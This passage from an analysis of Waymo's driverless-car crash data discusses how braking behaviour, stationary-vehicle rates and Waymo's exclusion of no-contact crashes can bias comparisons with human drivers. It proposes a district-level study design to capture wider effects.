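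If abrupt braking causes more drivers to hit a driverless car from behind, the ratio falls and the car looks better. Teoh and colleagues' figures for Waymo give a similar ratio of 0.15, from 2 crashes of the first kind and 13 of the second. If gentler braking had prevented about half of those 13, the ratio would have roughly doubled, even though Waymo's cars would have been in fewer crashes.

Jang sees no sign of this effect in the data, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact somewhat less often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it. The rate per mile is better evidence, and by that measure other drivers ran into Waymo's cars no more often than into human-driven cars, and probably less often. Neither figure rules out that smoother driving could have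 prevented some of those crashes.

In other types of crash, driverless cars were stationary unusually often. When two vehicles going the same way sideswiped each other, the driverless car had stopped in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. The figures don't show whether the car had stopped because it detected the other vehicle approaching, which would count in its favour, or was blocking a lane where nobody expected it, which would count against it.

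Waymo's comparison with human drivers misses some of the effects its cars have on other drivers. If someone swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits another car, the company leaves the crash out because nothing touched the Waymo. It has a sound reason for this rule, since police records don't list vehicles that made no contact. But both cars in the collision are human-driven, so in a benchmark from the same city and year, such as Teoh and colleagues', the crash counts against human drivers. The rule can also hide benefits. If a driverless car keeps to the speed limit and the drivers behind it slow down too, any resulting drop in their crashes lowers the human benchmark instead of improving Waymo's record.

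To find these effects, researchers could borrow the design of the German petrol station study. They would compare the number of crashes among all vehicles in districts with many driverless cars and in similar districts with few. The result would include harm and benefit to people who never collided with a driverless car. Any effect would have been hard to detect this way in 2021–2024, when human drivers covered more than 4,000 miles in Waymo's cities for every mile that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver.
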